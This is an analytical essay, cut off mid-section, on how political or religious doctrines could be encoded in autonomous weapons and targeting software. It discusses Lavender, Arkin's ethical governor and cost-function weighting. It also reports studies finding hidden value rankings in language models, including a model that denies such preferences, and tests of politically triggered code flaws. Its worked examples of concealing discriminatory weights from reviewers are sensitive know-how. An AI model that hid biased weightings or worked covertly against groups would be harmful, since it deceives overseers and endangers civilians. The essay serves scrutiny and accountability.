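# Ideological values in autonomous weapons: whether they can be built in, and what law and ethics would allow

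## What is an autonomous weapon, and what would make one ideological?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Such weapons are older than current artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy developed to shoot down incoming missiles, entered service in 1980. It searches, tracks and fires without operator input during an engagement. The international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that armed forces have so far used these weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in settings with few civilians, and that machine learning is likely to widen the range of both targets and settings.

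Because nobody approves each strike, people have to decide in advance what an autonomous weapon may attack. They write that decision into software as a category of targets and a way of recognising them. An army would normally choose targets such as enemy radars. A government could also try to target the members of a party or a faith, which would make the weapon ideological. No government has publicly confirmed having such a weapon.

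### One engagement, from activation to strike

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles an area until it finds something to hit. It targets air-defence radars. A crew can launch it into a designated area without knowing where any radar stands. It picks up radar emissions, and its software compares each signal with a stored library of hostile signatures. If a signal matches, the aircraft dives on the source without anyone confirming the match. The aircraft breaks off the attack if the radar stops emitting.

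According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's shorter account of the same research, people had judged before launch that active hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the signature library and set how confident a match must be. The machine then gathered the signals, assessed the match and selected one emitter. That last step matters legally because the duty to verify a target applies to the specific object attacked. In Sari's example, mobile rocket launchers may be lawful targets as a class, but the object the sensor has detected is an ice-cream van.

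The Harpy's signature library is a target profile, the set of sensor readings or data that a weapon treats as indicating a target. *Target profiles* (2019), by the British campaign group Article 36, describes such profiles as the common feature of all these weapons. A person using an ordinary gun or bomb chooses a place and a time, while a person using a sensor-triggered weapon describes a kind of thing, and the weapon strikes wherever and whenever its sensors register it.

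A weapon's target description seldom matches exactly what its users intend to hit. A common anti-personnel mine explodes under any weight above about 10 kilograms, so a soldier, a farmer or a large dog can set it off. An anti-vehicle mine set to 150 kilograms responds to a narrower range of targets, but a tractor will still trigger it.

The mine uses weight as a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for something the system cannot observe. The Harpy relies little on proxies, since a radar's signal is close to being the thing its users want to destroy. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli firm Rafael, relies on them more. Before a strike, its recognition mode learns what types of target look like. It then matches camera images against what it has learned.

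People are much harder to profile. Article 36's policy note *Targeting people* (2019) points out that a weapon aimed at them would have to work from contours, features or gestures, whereas the legal test is whether someone belongs to an armed group, is taking part in the fighting or has surrendered. According to the note, detecting a firearm would not be enough to determine this, even together with clothing, height and location. Political allegiance and religious belief are no easier to sense, so a weapon meant to act on them would also need proxies, and it would hit anyone who matched those proxies.

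Weapons that determine on their own whom to fight remain hypothetical. Commentators most often cite the Turkish Kargu-2 as a possible example. This loitering munition was reportedly used in Libya in 2020, and a United Nations panel credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari replies that the panel's account does not establish that the munition developed and validated its own targets on board. At the other extreme, a missile that flies to coordinates a person chose does not select any targets. Most of the legal interest is in weapons between these two cases, where users define a category of target and software finds the targets that fit it.

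Lawyers disagree about how much of the legal judgement users can complete before activating the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, wants users to be satisfied at activation that every possible strike will be lawful. Sari answers that there is no specific object to assess at that point. Either way, people define the target category beforehand, and that is the most obvious place to build in a doctrine.

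### The working definition in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its Dutch chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and without a human operator intervening, in a passage quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026).

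Whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained just before the adoption that the definition does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria and had not taken them up. A drone sold for strikes that an operator approves would therefore seem to qualify if it also has a mode in which it attacks on its own.

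The chair also distinguished between classes of target and specific targets. A system falls within the characterisation if personnel name a class, such as a type of vehicle, and the system determines which vehicles to attack, but not if the personnel have themselves identified the particular formation to be hit. He called the wording a "working characterization", and Türkiye put on record that it reads the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings, so the text is not a binding definition.

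Other definitions are similar. The ICRC (2026) also refers to weapons that select and engage targets once activated, and the United States Department of Defense expressly includes weapons that operators can override but need not direct. Lundgren and Wood find all these definitions too broad. A system built only to destroy objects can cause deaths when debris falls on inhabited areas, so the Geneva wording covers it. A strict reading of "can", however, excludes a weapon that is temporarily broken. They would keep the common formula as a base and add details for each purpose. The breadth matters little for the study of encoded doctrine, because the relevant feature is the absence of a person between the match and the attack.

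### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. Israel's Habsora is one example. According to press reports and legal scholarship that Sari cites, it cross-references telecommunications, imagery and location data, for instance to check that a flagged telephone is at a given address, and suggests targets to analysts. At least one human decision comes between its suggestions and any use of force, so it is not classed as an autonomous weapon. That exclusion can mislead, because software with a human in charge may still contribute to a significant increase in civilian deaths, as Conn et al. (2025) warn in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*.

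Evidence about such software bears on autonomous weapons because both compare data with a profile, using categories and thresholds that someone chose. If a recommendation tool flags members of one community more readily than others, the same model given the same data inside a weapon would flag them too. Sari also observes that some recommendation tools leave the operator with little to do except confirm the result. If nobody made a decision between the tool's recommendation and a launcher firing, the tool could become part of an autonomous weapon under the June 2026 draft of the Geneva text, which covered a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components".

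The inference is limited because a headquarters has far more data and computing power than a munition can carry, and because analysts may catch mistakes that an unattended weapon would act on. Findings about decision-support systems are therefore good evidence of how an encoded category sorts people, but weaker evidence of how many people a weapon using it would kill.

### What makes a rule ideological

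An ideological rule makes the use of force depend on a contested political or religious doctrine, or on people's beliefs or allegiance, instead of their military status or conduct. This is a working definition, as the term has no settled legal meaning. It is narrower than "a rule that expresses values" because every rule about killing expresses values, including the rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict.

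Three duties in that law recur in the debate. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise harm to civilians.

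Code that stops an attack on a wounded soldier reflects a moral view, but it is not ideological under this definition, because it implements duties that states have accepted and responds to the soldier's condition rather than his opinions. This holds even though a few people reject the law of war altogether.

National policy is also political without being ideological in this sense. In NATO's targeting process, as Sari describes it, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, first makes a political decision about which sets of targets planners may consider. Reviewers later check each candidate against the law and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that define when forces may use force. Some objects go on a no-strike list. A government might spare a power station because it wants a working electricity supply after the war. That political choice is based on the object's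 usefulness, not on anyone's faith or party. But rules of engagement can contain almost anything, and if a government included "attack the adherents of this sect", that rule would be ideological even though it was part of the rules of engagement.

Unintended bias has a different origin. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the same Geneva group, has a separate provision for states to prevent and mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". Such bias can arise in signature strikes, drone attacks in which forces target groups of men who display characteristics associated with terrorist activity, without knowing their identities. Article 36 reports the criticism that these categories are gendered and racialised, and that civilian men of "military age" lose protection as a result. Planners need not have intended this, but if they discover the skew and keep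 it because they consider the whole group hostile, they have adopted it as a rule. An outside observer would see the same strikes in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence of design decisions, such as specifications, test reports and orders.

The definition is hardest to apply to a government's list of "terrorist" organisations. A government might load such a list into a weapon and program it to attack members of the listed groups. Some of these may be organised armed groups fighting that government in an armed conflict. Their members may be lawful targets if they have a continuous combat function, roughly a lasting role as a fighter. Other people are civilians, who lose their protection from direct attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

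One way to test the rule is to delete the list and ask whether the person would still be a target. If the weapon's users employ the list only to identify the enemy, and then require evidence of a fighting role, a person who meets that requirement would still be a target. In that case the list is national policy and the rest is an attempt to apply IHL. If being listed is enough, the group's bookkeeper, preacher and voters are targets only because of the list, and the rule is ideological even if the officials who wrote it sincerely see it as a security measure. Where a single entry covers a movement with both a political party and an armed wing, the users would need to separate fighters from other members within that entry.

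The test is harder to apply in practice because software cannot observe a continuous combat function and must rely on proxies. A specification might limit targets to fighters, while the profile used to find them registers attendance at a certain mosque or frequent phone calls to a party office. The written rule would be lawful, but the weapon would select people by faith or politics. Conversely, a party militia may wear the party's badge on its uniform, and a profile that matches the badge could be picking out soldiers, provided that ordinary supporters do not wear it. Both the written rule and the readings that trigger it therefore need examination. Even then, the definition leaves some cases unclear, because governments sincerely disagree about which groups are armed enemies and which are political opponents.

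### Four sample rules

Four invented rules make these questions concrete.

| Name | Wording | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance rule | Treat members of a named political party as targets. | Who may be attacked |
| Weighting rule | Count the expected deaths of one religious community at half when estimating civilian harm. | How much harm to bystanders is acceptable |
| Restraint rule | Never strike near a place of worship during prayers, whatever the faith. | When the weapon must hold fire |
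| Loyalty rule | Obey only commanders approved by the ruling party, and never act against it. | Whose orders take effect, and who is exempt from attack |

The allegiance rule is the clearest case, since it selects targets by party membership instead of military status. The weighting rule changes how harm to people near a target is weighed, without making anyone a target for their beliefs, and it needs software that estimates civilian harm. Sari reports wide agreement that current systems cannot make the value-laden judgements proportionality requires, so for now the weighting rule would fit more easily into planning software that a person consults before launch.

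It is debatable whether the restraint rule is ideological. A devout government might adopt it out of reverence and a secular one because crowds gather at prayer times, but the weapon would behave the same way in both cases. The rule also treats every faith alike, so it is a useful test of any argument that condemns all encoded values. The loyalty rule mostly concerns command. It makes force depend on the allegiance of the officer giving the order, and its second half protects the ruling party from attack whatever that party's forces are doing.

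Only the allegiance rule requires a target profile that represents people. The other three rules could operate in a weapon that attacks only radars and tanks. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons whose target profile represents one or more persons. This ban would cover any weapon that used the allegiance rule, so no one would have to decide whether the rule was ideological.

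## How could a doctrine be put into a targeting system?

A government could put a doctrine into a targeting system when deciding what counts as a target, how certain the software must be, how much harm to bystanders is acceptable, or whose commands the weapon will carry out. Some of these decisions would be written in sentences an inspector could read, but others would appear only as a changed number or a slightly different pattern in a trained model.

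Most published designs for such software come from researchers who want weapons to comply with the law of war. None of the designs below includes an ideological rule, but software that applies a legal rule can usually apply any other rule written in the same form.

### Categories, labels and training data

The most direct route is the target profile. Adding a signature to the Harpy's library adds a kind of target. A government that wanted the allegiance rule could try the same with people, using a file of known party members. Intelligence staff would compile the file, and anyone who could open it would see who was in it, but an inspector might still need the party's membership records to work out what those people had in common.

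Machine learning makes a category harder to inspect. Developers label examples and train a model to find what examples with the same label have in common. Nobody writes down the resulting criteria, so a doctrine would enter through the labels.

Lavender, a decision-support system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza, shows how this could happen. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), it scores residents by the suspected likelihood that they belong to an armed group. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division, described a tool for finding new terrorists. Human Rights Watch believes that this was either Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. Its algorithm started with people the military already suspected of links to a militant group, looked for characteristics they shared, then searched the general population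 for others who had them. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of the unit, describes a similar machine and suggests what might raise a person's score, such as belonging to a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones.

The results depend heavily on whom the developers label as militants at the start. Human Rights Watch points out that in the West Bank the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to banned groups. It does not claim to know which definitions Lavender's developers used, but definitions this broad could expose more civilians to attack. Israeli intelligence sources told journalists that the training data included some Palestinian civil defence workers, according to the Fortune article *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024). A model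 that learns from rescue workers labelled as militants will tend to give other rescue workers high scores, even though nobody wrote a rule targeting them.

Developers and analysts choose the labels for the training data, and the commander who later uses the system's scores may never see those labels. An auditor would need the training examples and the labelling instructions, because little can be learned about either from the finished model. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024) treats data as a key point for building in legal compliance before deployment. A doctrine could also be built in through the data.

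### Limits and weights

A military can also set policy by choosing a single number. According to reports that Human Rights Watch reviewed, Israeli officers set the score above which Lavender could mark a person as a target. With a lower threshold, the same model would mark more people.

The weighting rule works in a similar way, as an example with invented numbers shows. Planners set a limit of 10 expected civilian deaths for each strike. The software estimates that a particular strike would kill 12 civilians, all from one religious community, and rejects it. With the weighting rule, the software counts each of those deaths as half, for a total of 6, and approves the strike even though the target, the bomb and the people in the building are the same.

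The software approves a strike when 0.5*c* + *o* is no more than 10, where *c* is the number of expected deaths in that community and *o* is the number of other expected deaths, so approval depends partly on which community the bystanders belong to.

| Expected deaths in the community | Other expected deaths | Real total | Total under the weighting rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 | Approved |
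| 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 | Approved |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 10.5 | Refused |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Refused |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Approved |

Where everyone nearby belongs to the community, the real limit has doubled to 20. The official limit is still 10, and no approved strike would be logged as a breach. A reviewer would have to see the formula or the unweighted estimates to notice the difference. Whoever writes the harm-estimation software could set the weight, and so could a headquarters with access to its settings.

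The rule would also require data on who the bystanders are, as well as how many there are. Armed forces may already have data that would help. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza in the source code of an Israeli military website, along with the surnames of the largest extended families in each block. The data resembled what the press had described in the army's systems for monitoring evacuations and planning operations. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how it was used, and did not report that anyone had weighted deaths by family.

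### The reported limits in Gaza

Press reports describe a real policy that set numerical limits on civilian deaths. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, cited two sources who said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior Hamas operative Lavender marked. When the target was a battalion or brigade commander, the army reportedly authorised more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions. The sources were anonymous, and Meyer noted that Fortune could not verify their accounts.

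Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises a later New York Times investigation, which drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The newspaper reported that an order issued after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians were at risk. From November 2023, the military halved that limit for low-level targets. The newspaper also reported that officers often relied on a crude statistical model of civilian harm, based mainly on estimates of mobile phone use. If such a model undercounted civilians, the effect would be the same as giving each civilian life a weight below one, even if nobody intended it.

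The Israeli army (IDF) rejected much of the Lavender account. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify or predict who is a terrorist operative. It said its procedures require assessing military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually rather than by category. It later acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but maintained that its methods had complied with the law.

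RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, points out that nobody can fully check the reported claims unless the army opens its systems. Still, the 2023 presentation is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that the army uses AI to predict membership. The evidence for a numerical limit is fairly strong, because two investigations found similar figures and the army confirmed a change in its rules. However, some of the same people may have spoken to both sets of journalists.

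The reported limit on civilian deaths varied with the target's rank, a military criterion rather than an ideological one. Neither investigation describes a limit that varied with the bystanders' religion, or software that enforced the limit by itself. The limit is still a precedent for the method, because commanders put a number on acceptable civilian deaths and, by these accounts, changed it within weeks. The researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), concluded from their own analysis that Lavender violates IHL.

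### Arkin's ethical governor

Software can also check a proposed strike against written rules and block it if it breaks them. The best-known design is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin and his students built a prototype and tested it in simulation. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that he proposed the wider project to the United States Army Research Office in 2006, and that it was unclear whether or when the Defense Department would use his system.

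The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that controls the robot and the weapons that it carries. It does not look for targets. It receives a proposed attack and works through these steps:

1. The robot's sensors supply a class for the target, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a measure of certainty. Staff set the minimum certainty before the mission.
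2. The governor turns the sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the authorised zone or close to a hospital.
3. It retrieves the active rules. One database holds the laws of war, and another holds the rules of engagement for the current mission.
4. It checks the prohibitions. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
5. It checks the obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If none applies, it also blocks the attack. A strike therefore needs a positive instruction as well as the absence of a prohibition.
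6. It compares weapons and release points, looking for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least damage to everything else. A table sets how much damage is acceptable for a target of that importance. If no combination is acceptable, the governor blocks the attack.

Whenever it blocks an attack, the governor also notifies the operator and the planning software which rule was responsible.

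In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it was allowed to attack. The control software proposed a strike, but the governor blocked it because the location matched a prohibition on attacking near cultural landmarks. In another simulation, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building. It chose one that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi, because the table allowed limited harm for a target of that importance.

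The restraint rule would fit easily into this design. The rule that protected the cemetery also covers buildings dedicated to religion, so engineers would only need to add a condition about prayer times. The restraint rule would also be easy to find afterwards, because each rule has its own record with its origin, a plain-language description and a logical formula. Mission staff can change the rules of engagement, but changing the stored laws of war requires special permission under a two-key procedure.

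The allegiance rule would be harder to add openly. A government could write "engage members of this party" as an obligation, but the governor checks prohibitions first, and a working rule against attacking civilians would block the strike. The government could delete that prohibition, which would leave a gap in the database. It could also train the sensors to classify party members as combatants. The governor would then approve attacks on them with all its legal rules intact, because it accepts the sensors' classification. Arkin acknowledged that accurate target recognition was a major assumption of the work.

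Arkin intended the design to be general. He told Robohub, a robotics website, that his team had already developed a version for health care. How well the governor constrains a weapon depends on the rules its owners load into it.

### Costs and rewards

The governor's last step uses a cost function, a formula that scores the options so that software can choose among them. Arkin's prototype estimates casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces, as well as structural damage, and combines these estimates into a measure of "carnage". The designers decide what goes into the measure and how much each part counts.

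If the weapon's targeting formula discounted the deaths of one community, the weapon might carry out the same number of strikes but would tend to choose release points that put more of the harm on that community. Each strike could look acceptable on its own, so an investigator without the formula would need to compare casualties across many strikes to detect the discount.

Developers could use reinforcement learning, in which a system gets numerical feedback during training and learns the behaviour that earns the highest total reward. A reward for destroying one party's offices would make the system seek them out. The finished system need not contain the reward formula, so an inspector would have to ask for the training records or test how the system behaves. Using a reward to instil a political doctrine in a weapon is hypothetical.

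### Humanitarian law as formulas

Arkin encodes the laws of war mostly as conditions that are true or false. Proportionality is harder to write this way because it compares civilian harm with military advantage. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers set out how software might make the comparison, using a hypothetical system that takes over all of a commander's legal tests. Their position paper has no working prototype, and they concede that some functions, such as telling combatants from civilians, may still be very difficult to implement.

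They write the proportionality test as a ratio. IH is the incidental harm expected from an attack, MA is the military advantage, and *p* is the point beyond which harm becomes excessive:

IH / MA ≤ *p*

The system classes an attack as legal if it meets this condition and illegal otherwise. Two more formulas cover the duty to reduce harm. If two targets offer about the same advantage, the system selects the one whose attack would harm fewer civilians. When it compares weapons and methods, it selects the combination with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage.

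To apply these formulas, the system first lists the possible attacks and predicts their results and the probability of each result. It then scores the results for "values" such as military advantage and civilian life. Separate filters remove any attack that would breach a treaty, fall short of the commander's goals or fail one of the harm tests. The system ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage.

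Human annotators score example results on every value, and a model learns to predict the scores they would give. Kwik and colleagues want the legal filters to use explicit logic so that people can check them, but would allow less transparent methods, including neural networks, for predictions and scores. A doctrine could therefore affect the outcome without appearing in any legal rule.

In the earlier invented example, suppose the threshold *p* is 10 and the military advantage is 1. A strike expected to kill 12 civilians has a ratio of 12, so the system rejects it. Counting each death as half would lower the ratio to 6, and so would scoring the military advantage at 2. If the annotators valued the death of a rival party's official twice as highly as that of any other target, the system would approve the strike even with the civilian deaths counted correctly and the legal threshold unchanged.

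Kwik and colleagues discuss politics only briefly. They leave political and ethical considerations out of their framework because each state and military organisation has its own policies. The framework is meant to meet the requirements of IHL "at a minimum", and organisations can then add their own ethical, organisational and political requirements. They do not give an example of a political requirement or design a component to apply one. Since they describe the legal rules as universal and non-derogable, they probably had extra restrictions in mind, like those in rules of engagement.

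Where engineers put an addition determines whether it leaves the legal tests intact. An extra filter can only remove attacks from the list, so engineers could add the restraint rule as a filter without letting any unlawful attack pass. The weighting rule would have to change the harm scores, and the proportionality test would then let through attacks that it would otherwise reject.

### Language models

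A targeting system could also include a language model, for instance to turn a written order into a plan. Developers can give such a model values in several ways, all common in civilian products.

Fine-tuning means further training on selected examples, such as sample orders paired with the responses the developer wants. It changes a very large number of numerical parameters, and nobody can simply read the model's new ideological values from them. A developer can instead write a model constitution and use it to produce or grade training examples. Outsiders can read the constitution if the developer publishes it, as Anthropic has for its Claude models, but they cannot tell from the text how closely the model follows it.

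Standing instructions, by contrast, do not change the model. They are text that the operator supplies with every request, so the military unit running the system could replace them in minutes. They are also the easiest of these methods to inspect, provided the operator keeps old versions. All of this is an inference from how language models work elsewhere, and a trained value may not reliably change what a model does.

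### Whose orders count

The loyalty rule applies to commanders as well as targets. Arkin's governor already has a limited condition of this kind, since it permits an attack only while the robot is authorised to use lethal force and someone has assumed responsibility. A weapon could check authorisation with a digital credential, as a secure computer does when someone logs in.

A ruling party could impose a political test on a weapon's operators without mentioning the party in the software. The defence ministry could issue credentials only to officers the party had approved, and the weapon would accept their orders. An engineer examining the code would find an ordinary security check. The evidence of the political test would be in appointment records and the rules for issuing credentials.

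The second half of the rule, never acting against the party, would be more visible if engineers wrote it as a list of protected people and buildings. But such a list could not cover every case. If some of the party's soldiers attempted a coup, the software would need to determine which side represented the party.

### Doctrines that need interpretation

Software can check a name against a list or multiply a number by a weight. Applying an instruction such as "attack the enemies of the revolution" is much harder, because someone has to decide who those enemies are. Supporters of the same revolution may disagree about that, and their answer may change when the leadership changes.

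Much of Arkin's source material was already explicit, so he told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep." A government with a less explicit doctrine could ask officials to list the enemies in advance, but the weapon could then only apply that list and could not extend the doctrine to new cases.

Another method is to train a model on human judgements, which Kwik and colleagues chose partly because assessments of military advantage and civilian harm are subjective. For a contested doctrine, the choice of annotators would decide whose interpretation the weapon learned. If annotators from rival factions gave opposite scores, their average could represent a view that nobody held. The model would also keep applying old judgements until someone retrained it, even if the party had changed its position.

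A language model could apply a written doctrine to unforeseen situations, but officials could not know in advance how it would interpret the doctrine in every case. A government that wanted predictable behaviour would therefore have good reason to reduce its doctrine to lists, proxies and weights, even if its political texts were far more subtle.

### Measuring military values

A government that had encoded its values in a weapon would also want to test whether the weapon followed them. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is funding research on a related problem. It issued a call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), on 25 January 2024. The programme aims to create benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Research teams are to build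 simulations that can vary a scenario and make it progressively harder.

DARPA's ASIMOV programme does not put values into weapons. Its web page, *ASIMOV*, states that the programme is not developing autonomous systems or algorithms for them. The page defines "military operational values" as the principles, standards or qualities that people consider important and that guide military personnel during operations. Adherence to the commander's intent is a key part of the work.

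That definition does not specify which principles count. American contractors can refer to the Defense Department's AI principles, which call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Another government could use the same method with different values, including obedience to a party, and developers could then adjust a system until it scored well. This is an inference from the definition, and DARPA has not proposed it.

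DARPA (2024) announced on 19 December 2024 that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. The following May, the simulation company Duality AI (2025) said it was working with two of the teams, CoVar and Kitware. The programme has two phases and lasts 24 months, according to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. Counting from DARPA's announcement, it would end around December 2026. DARPA's web page still presents the benchmarks as a goal and gives no results.

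## Do values trained into AI models change what they do?

Training can give a language model political leanings, and several experiments suggest that these leanings affect its work as well as its stated opinions. There is weaker evidence that developers can make a model act on their chosen values every time. None of the experiments below involved a weapon. They tested general-purpose models of the kind that could turn written orders into plans or advise a headquarters, so they are less relevant to a munition whose only model recognises vehicles in camera images.

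### How forced choices become an exchange rate

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values in the pattern of a model's choices. They gave each model short descriptions of two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to pick whichever comes first. Their main experiment used 500 outcomes and 23 models.

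They then gave every outcome a score with an average μ and a spread σ, and adjusted the scores until they predicted the model's choices as well as possible. The predicted chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal averages give 50%, and a wide gap gives a probability near 0 or 100%. If a model's choices were random, no set of scores would predict them well. The scores fitted larger models' choices better, and the largest models had circular preferences (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*) less than 1% of the time.

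To compare lives, the researchers used outcomes involving different numbers of people from different countries. For each country they fitted a curve:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

*N* is the number of people, and *a* and *b* are constants for that country. The exchange rate between two countries is the pair of *N* values at which their curves give the same score. Suppose, with invented figures, that the curve for country X is ln *N* and the curve for country Y is ln *N* + 2.3. One life in Y scores 2.3, as do ten lives in X, so the exchange rate is ten to one.

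A modest gap in scores can produce a very large rate if the curves are shallow. If *a* were 0.5 for both countries instead of 1, the same gap of 2.3 would produce a rate of about a hundred to one.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the method gave an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States. A separate comparison by religion gave a rate of about ten Christian lives to one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

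If planning software applied these ratios when estimating civilian harm, it would be following something like the weighting rule, even though nobody had written one. But the ratios may not purely compare one life with another. Each option in the question is worded as an observation about the world, and the model chooses which state of the world it prefers. News about patients in a poor country may also imply something about its hospitals.

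### The dispute over what the choices mean

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the ranking of countries came from the lack of a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries in the original comparison, in both orders, three times. One version of the question offered four answers, each favouring one side to some degree, and the other added a fifth, "No preference".

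GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others when it had four answers to choose from. With five, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries got the same score.

Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated the problem. They found that a model with no preference often picks "A" regardless of what "A" contains, and they averaged over both orders so that this habit would produce a 50–50 result. Indifference alone should therefore have produced equal values, so the ranking suggests that GPT-4o had some leaning. But Khan and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with a model that would readily give up ten lives for one. Either the leaning was weak, or GPT-4o had learned that declining to rank nationalities is the acceptable answer. Khan and colleagues' experiment cannot determine the size of the ratios, because they averaged the ratings and did not fit curves.

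The forced version is closer to a weapon in one respect, because software that must pick one of two release points has no neutral answer unless engineers provide one, such as breaking ties at random. A leaning too weak to show up in ordinary conversation could still determine which of two groups is harmed.

Khan and colleagues also put 180 survey questions to each of five models, changing only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between the populations of different countries. In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking a model to give its reasons first, or to act as a career coach instead of a hiring manager, changed some of its preferences.

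By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores of GPT-4o and a smaller version stayed stable across seven languages, spelling mistakes, different labels for the options and long stretches of unrelated code. The two results are compatible, because Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording but always asked for a choice between two options, while Khan and colleagues also varied the kind of answer they would accept. Khan and colleagues accept that stable preferences may exist in narrow circumstances, and they do not claim that such tests are worthless.

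The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium repeated the exercise with a similar method in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*. According to the version that Pirate Wires republished (2025), the test covered models current in October 2025 and added race, sex and immigration status. Only one model came close to valuing races and sexes equally. This is some evidence that newer models' forced choices were still uneven, but the work had no peer review, and its method is open to the same objection.

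Forced choices can still be informative. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The choices were about which life people would want for themselves, so the experiment does not show how GPT-5.4 would weigh the lives of strangers.

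Political opinions in the ordinary sense are easier to find. Mazeika and colleagues had models make forced choices among 150 proposals for American policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and compared them with politicians simulated by a language model. The models clustered together on the left, but the comparison depends on how well the simulation imitated the politicians.

A model's leaning on some issues is also a poor guide to its leaning on others. Khan and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that usually gave liberal answers gave conservative ones about religion. In their own analysis, a model's position on one or two cultural dimensions predicted its overall cultural grouping little better than chance. A government could not assume that a model whose answers matched its economic programme would also give answers that matched its view of a religious minority.

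### Code for disfavoured groups

A leaning matters more for weapons if it changes what a model does when nobody has asked for its opinion. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option that had the highest score for that model. This shows some link between the scores and freely written answers, but answering a question about a painting is very different from taking an action.

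Computer code is closer, because it does something when it runs. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of the customer, some of which mentioned groups or places sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. It sent each combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model. The customer's identity was irrelevant to the programming tasks.

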